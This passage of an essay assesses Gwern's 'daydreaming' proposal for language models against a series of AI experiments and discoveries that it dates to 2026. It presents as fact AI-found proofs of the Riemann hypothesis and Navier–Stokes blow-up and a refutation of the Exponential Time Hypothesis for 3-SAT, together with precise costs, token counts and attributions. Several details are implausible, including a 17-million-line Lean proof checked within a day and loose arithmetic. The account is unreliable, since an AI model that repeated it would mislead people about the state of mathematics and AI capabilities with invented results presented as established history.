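In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) ran a much more controlled experiment, but it tested interruptions in a stream of text rather than pairs of facts. He used three base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. Each continued an opening sentence for 4,500 tokens without being given a task. Without interruptions, his main model soon began producing repetition, tables of numbers or exam answer keys.

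Ono Filho compared 24 conditions, with ten opening sentences in each. In some, the program made the model less likely to repeat recent words. In others, it also inserted the start of a new subject every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Claude Opus 5 then scored short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, connection and coherence, based only on text the model had written.

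On the main model, discouraging repetition raised the average surprise score from 0.45 to 1.60, and adding a new subject every 150 tokens raised it further, to 3.02. A paragraph break without a new subject had no detectable effect. The gain from new subjects was between 1.2 and 1.4 points, depending on how often the program inserted them and whether he excluded passages the model had copied from its own earlier text. On ten new opening sentences, the gain was 1.5 points, or 0.8 with copied passages excluded.

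The scores for connection were more misleading. New subjects seemed to raise them by 2.4 points, but only 0.7 remained after Ono Filho removed the copied passages. The program had been rotating through the same four inserted sentences, and the model had started to repeat what it wrote after each one. The judge was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it often scored repeated text as a clever return to an earlier theme. The surprising passages also didn't make the texts good as a whole. When the judge was given whole texts, no condition averaged more than 2.5 on any measure, and the interrupted texts read as a series of fresh starts.

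Adding a judge to the loop did not improve the results. In the original design, a judge that found a promising passage could steer the model back to the opening, but it reviewed 80 passages on the main model and approved none. Ono Filho then tried a judge that cancelled the next interruption if it approved the current passage. It approved 40 of 300 passages, and the results were no better than with interruptions on a fixed schedule. This is only weak evidence against Gwern's design, because these judges controlled when the model stayed on a subject, whereas his critic selects which ideas to save.

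Ono Filho also tried a problem with an external verifier. In online bin packing, a program has to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. The model wrote functions for choosing a bin, and a separate program tested them. With a new suggestion every 300 tokens, the average number of valid functions per run rose from 2.0 to 9.2, and the number of distinct ones from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best function in each run was no better than before.

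This result is worse than expected from the increase in distinct functions. If all the distinct functions were independent draws of the same average quality, the run with 5.1 of them would contain the best one about three quarters of the time. The extra functions were probably weaker, or else the model had reached its limit. Its prompt already included a standard method called best fit, and in each condition no more than one run in twenty beat it. Gwern's loop would feed the best functions back to the model for further improvement. Ono Filho didn't do this, but he names it as the next experiment.

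### Saving the results

AI companies have started to process their models' memories between sessions, which sounds similar to Gwern's proposal. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming for developers who build agents with Claude. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes, useful ways of working and a team's shared preferences.

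According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, Claude reads an existing store of memories together with up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries and adding new insights. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can discard the new one after reviewing it.

The feature consolidates memory. Its "new insights" come from patterns in the agent's own work, and the documentation describes no step that pairs unrelated facts to see what they have in common. The feature is closer to the replay of memories during sleep, which Gwern distinguishes from the process he has in mind.

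Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on this work, gives an example from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building near a mountain and kept returning to a route it had already covered. While dreaming, it compared its notes with the original record of the game and corrected the error. It then reached the next city, while a version that kept the faulty notes never did.

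This kind of correction depends on an accurate record. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested what happens when the record contains errors. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its notes every night, after Zou had corrupted between 5 and 40 per cent of the day's messages. He was testing a theory that dreams distort recent experience to stop the brain from learning it too literally, so he expected some corruption to help the agent apply its knowledge to new tasks. He found no such benefit in any of 30 runs, though the test was too small to detect a slight one.

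The harm depended on how believable the errors were. When Zou inserted text from *Moby-Dick*, the agent recognised that it didn't belong and left it out of its notes. When he put plausible wrong details into 40 per cent of the messages, the agent's accuracy after ten nights fell from 76 to 60 per cent. Correct information elsewhere in the record often didn't help. When he altered some of the messages containing an answer but left at least one intact, the agent answered correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without corruption.

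A day-dreaming loop would tend to store believable errors, because its critic would already have rejected the obvious nonsense. Zou's agent had reason to treat its transcripts as a record of real events, but a loop could label each saved idea as a guess and keep the two passages it came from, so that a later call could check the idea against them. Zou didn't test whether such labels would prevent the damage.

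## The discoveries of 2026 and the forecasts drawn from the essay

In the first discussions of the essay, in 2025, readers disputed Gwern's premise that LLMs had made no breakthrough. Some cited Google's results. The best known came from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced that May. In AlphaEvolve, an LLM proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and a database stores the best ones for use in later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. One reader called this brute force in a well-established field, but still a breakthrough.

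AlphaEvolve has most of the parts of the day-dreaming loop, including a generator, an external verifier and a growing store. But a person, rather than the system, chooses the problem and writes the test.

Readers on LessWrong argued about smaller examples. One commenter dismissed a mathematical result as a step the researchers could have filled in themselves, and suspected that LLMs suggest many ideas in chemistry but people only hear about the ones that work. The reader who had shared the essay replied that a single example, even a lucky one, was enough to disprove the premise. This reader preferred to ask whether an LLM could produce and recognise scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do, which is a better question than Gwern's because one success can't settle it.

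### How the discoveries were made

The essay's premise that language models rarely make discoveries no longer holds. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company called this the first prominent open problem that AI had solved autonomously. AI solved more famous problems in the autumn.

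In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation at about the same time.

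On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Three months earlier Anthropic had reported a smaller result on the same subject, which Claude found while trying to prove the hypothesis.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Guidance during the work | Amount of search | Check |
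|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Extensive | About six weeks of joint work | Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Not stated | None for the core algorithm | 14 million output tokens | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff | Staff redirected agents and shared ideas between groups | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | Lean |
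| Smaller Riemann result | An Anthropic employee, who asked for the full hypothesis | Mostly encouragement | 31 million output tokens | Lean and two mathematicians |

The Navier–Stokes proof took about 9,000 times as many tokens as the 3-SAT algorithm. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the proof's cost in the "millions of dollars". The 3-SAT algorithm took 14 million tokens, enough for only 7,000 random pairs in the earlier cost example, which is too few to expect even one good idea. A search with a clear target can therefore take very little compute, even when the target is a famous problem.

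OpenAI's staff did a lot to steer the Navier–Stokes search. On 1 September they heard a rumour that two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used the company's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

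Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the method. The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour helped determine where the agents looked.

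Alpöge contributed more to the Riemann proof. He noticed that two ideas worked together in a simplified setting and led Claude to a comparable situation in the real problem, after which, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. The Lean version has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more than people had ever written in the language. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks, one of them using an independently written checker, finished without errors the next day. This is an extreme case of the generator–verifier gap, since a computer could confirm the proof within a day even though no person had read it in full.

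Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so checking takes a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that designed proteins using reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. Testing every design is practical at that rate, but it would not be for a loop that finds one good idea in 10,000 pairs. A protein that binds its target also needs much more development before it can become a medicine.

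### What the cases do to the explanations

None of these accounts describes a model training on its own findings while it searched. OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, but that training had been under way since 28 August, and OpenAI doesn't link it to what the agents found. The agents passed on their progress in text, through 2.7 million messages and the summaries that staff made with Codex. This counts against Gwern's stronger claim about fixed weights and fits the milder reading, on which good notes can replace much of continual learning. Learning still mattered, since developers trained much better models between 2025 and 2026, but it happened before the search.

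The lack of background thinking explains even less. The searches whose start is documented began with a prompt and stayed on an assigned task, and Gwern himself observed that stray insights stop coming during this kind of focused work. He was closer to right when he suggested that LLMs were cheap partly because companies avoided running them for long periods. The Navier–Stokes agents ran for more than three days.

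Scott Alexander's explanation is that discoveries depend on good hunches about where to look. This fits the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs, where people supplied some of the hunches. Anthropic reports no human input into the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, so the explanation fits that case only if Claude had good hunches of its own.

Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested bigger models, better scaffolding and training aimed at making connections. Companies improved models and scaffolding together, so these cases can't show how much each contributed. But OpenAI says the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was a general-purpose model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics or given scaffolding to search through proof strategies, so that result apparently didn't require specialised training.

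Models may also have failed in 2025 because they stopped too early. In the smaller Riemann result, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, then told it to try again and sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found the result. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the prompt for another OpenAI proof told the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. Few of the tens of millions of people whose chats Gwern counts as missed opportunities would have pressed a model this hard.

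Every result in the table passed an external check, which gives some support to the readers who doubted LLMs as critics. But companies had good reason to choose problems that a computer can check, so the cases don't show how well a model would judge ideas about history or economics. A proof checker doesn't provide understanding either. OpenAI called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

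### Connections nobody asked for

Patel wanted a connection that nobody had asked about, which is different from solving a famous problem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already 167 years old when Alpöge and Claude proved it.

The smaller Riemann result comes closest to Patel's example. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent by combining a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work that made a set of techniques from 1973 usable without assuming the hypothesis. The pieces were already in print, as with Swanson's magnesium paper. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had made the connection before. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of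 Sumner's request.

Still, the connection was on the subject of the prompt, as it would be if a model asked to cure migraine suggested magnesium. Gwern's loop would have to select migraine as a subject without being prompted.

The Erdős result also came from combining known ideas. The blogger vzocca argues in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the combination was its only original contribution, since every technique in it already existed. If so, the result is good evidence for the part of Gwern's proposal that involves searching old facts for new ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician interviewed in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks people made little progress because they believed the conjecture. She says the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking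 for one. So the model's advantage may have been that it looked where experts didn't, which is part of what random sampling is supposed to achieve.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose what to try, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so differences in programming skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the models of that December were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, which might help explain why discoveries were scarce in 2025.

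Alexander thought an automated search would need better heuristics, and TasteVal suggests that models now have them for at least one kind of research. But each TasteVal task had a goal, and each experiment returned a result that could guide the next choice. Gwern's loop, which draws two facts from a store, has no such goal or results to guide it. The test can't show whether a model would recognise a promising pair before spending 2,000 tokens on it, which is the ability that would save the loop the most money.

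### Who pays, and who can copy

Gwern expects only power users, researchers and autonomous agents to pay the "daydreaming tax", the cost of background search. He suggests that AI companies might spend billions of dollars on the search, because it would give them private training data when they run short of new human writing. Most customers would get cheap models trained on the results, and companies would reserve the most expensive service for work such as research and development.

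In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This fits Gwern's guess about who would pay for expensive AI, but the figure doesn't separate background search from other use. The report also describes agents doing research tasks that people give them. At the prices in the earlier example, $2,400 would buy 1.2 million random pairs, which would yield 120 good ideas and 12,000 bad ones that the critic had wrongly accepted. Reviewing them at $10 each would cost about $120,000, which researchers at a leading company couldn't afford, even though they can apparently afford the tax.

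Gwern also thinks daydreaming would protect a company from distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger model's answers. *LLM Daydreaming* argues that a rival can only copy answers to questions it knows to ask, and nobody knows to ask about an unexpected connection. This is plausible for a single rare idea. If one pair in 10,000 is good, a rival asking about random pairs would need about 10,000 questions to find each good idea, as the original loop did.

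The protection is weaker for general ability. If training on daydreams makes a model better at reasoning, the improvement will show in its answers to ordinary questions, and a rival can copy those. An idea also stops being secret once a company publishes it or sells a product based on it. Gwern goes too far when he says that anyone who knew what to ask wouldn't need the model, because mathematicians knew what to ask about the Riemann hypothesis and still couldn't answer it.

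Distillation is a real concern for American companies. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters later quoted an unnamed US official who considered distillation the main reason the Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These reports show why a company would want the protection Gwern describes, but not whether daydreaming would provide it. A direct test would compare a distilled model with the original on connections the original had found by background search.

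### Forecasts about the pace of AI

The LessWrong reader who shared the essay assumed that AI needs something like Gwern's loop before it can automate research. If only AI companies will pay for the search, the reader argued, their internal models should become far more capable than the ones they sell. Governments and the public would then see less of what AI can do, and people might still deny that AI can have new ideas after it had already had some. The reader also expected a slower takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly improves by doing AI research), because models would have to be expensive before they could become cheap. But many copies can search at once, so progress could be unusually fast in fields where the main obstacle is a lack of insight.

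There is a gap between internal and public models. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model that it called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used internal versions of Claude for both the smaller Riemann result and the 3-SAT algorithm. But OpenAI's model had begun training only four days before the effort started. Any company has its newest model before its customers do, with or without daydreaming, so a gap alone doesn't support the reader's explanation. The reader also feared that discoveries would go unnoticed, which hasn't happened with these results. OpenAI published its proof three days after the agents found it, and Anthropic published the 3-SAT algorithm after eleven days. Both companies had commercial reasons to announce a success quickly, and might be less open about a discovery that improved their own models.

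The forecasts about speed depend on the field. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent would do in about 100 years of running continuously, so OpenAI could buy speed. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that some insights don't even need much money. Protein design still has to wait for laboratory tests, however many agents suggest designs. The reader also said that the effect depends on how much a field is held back by a lack of insight rather than by other things, such as experiments.

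Patel used the same puzzle to forecast faster progress. If models lack only the general intelligence to use what they have memorised, he argued, they should make enormous gains once they acquire that intelligence. He put this to Kokotajlo in the interview about AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander helped write. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario "does not really take that into account very much" and might therefore underestimate the rate of progress. He added that the scenario was a median guess and could also be too fast in other ways.

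In that scenario, AI systems in the first half of 2027 program extremely well but still lack research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 had passed human experts in research taste by October 2026, as measured by TasteVal's eight tasks, so the scenario may have underestimated the pace of progress on this one ability. But TasteVal doesn't test whether the improvement came from connecting distant facts, the advantage Patel had in mind.
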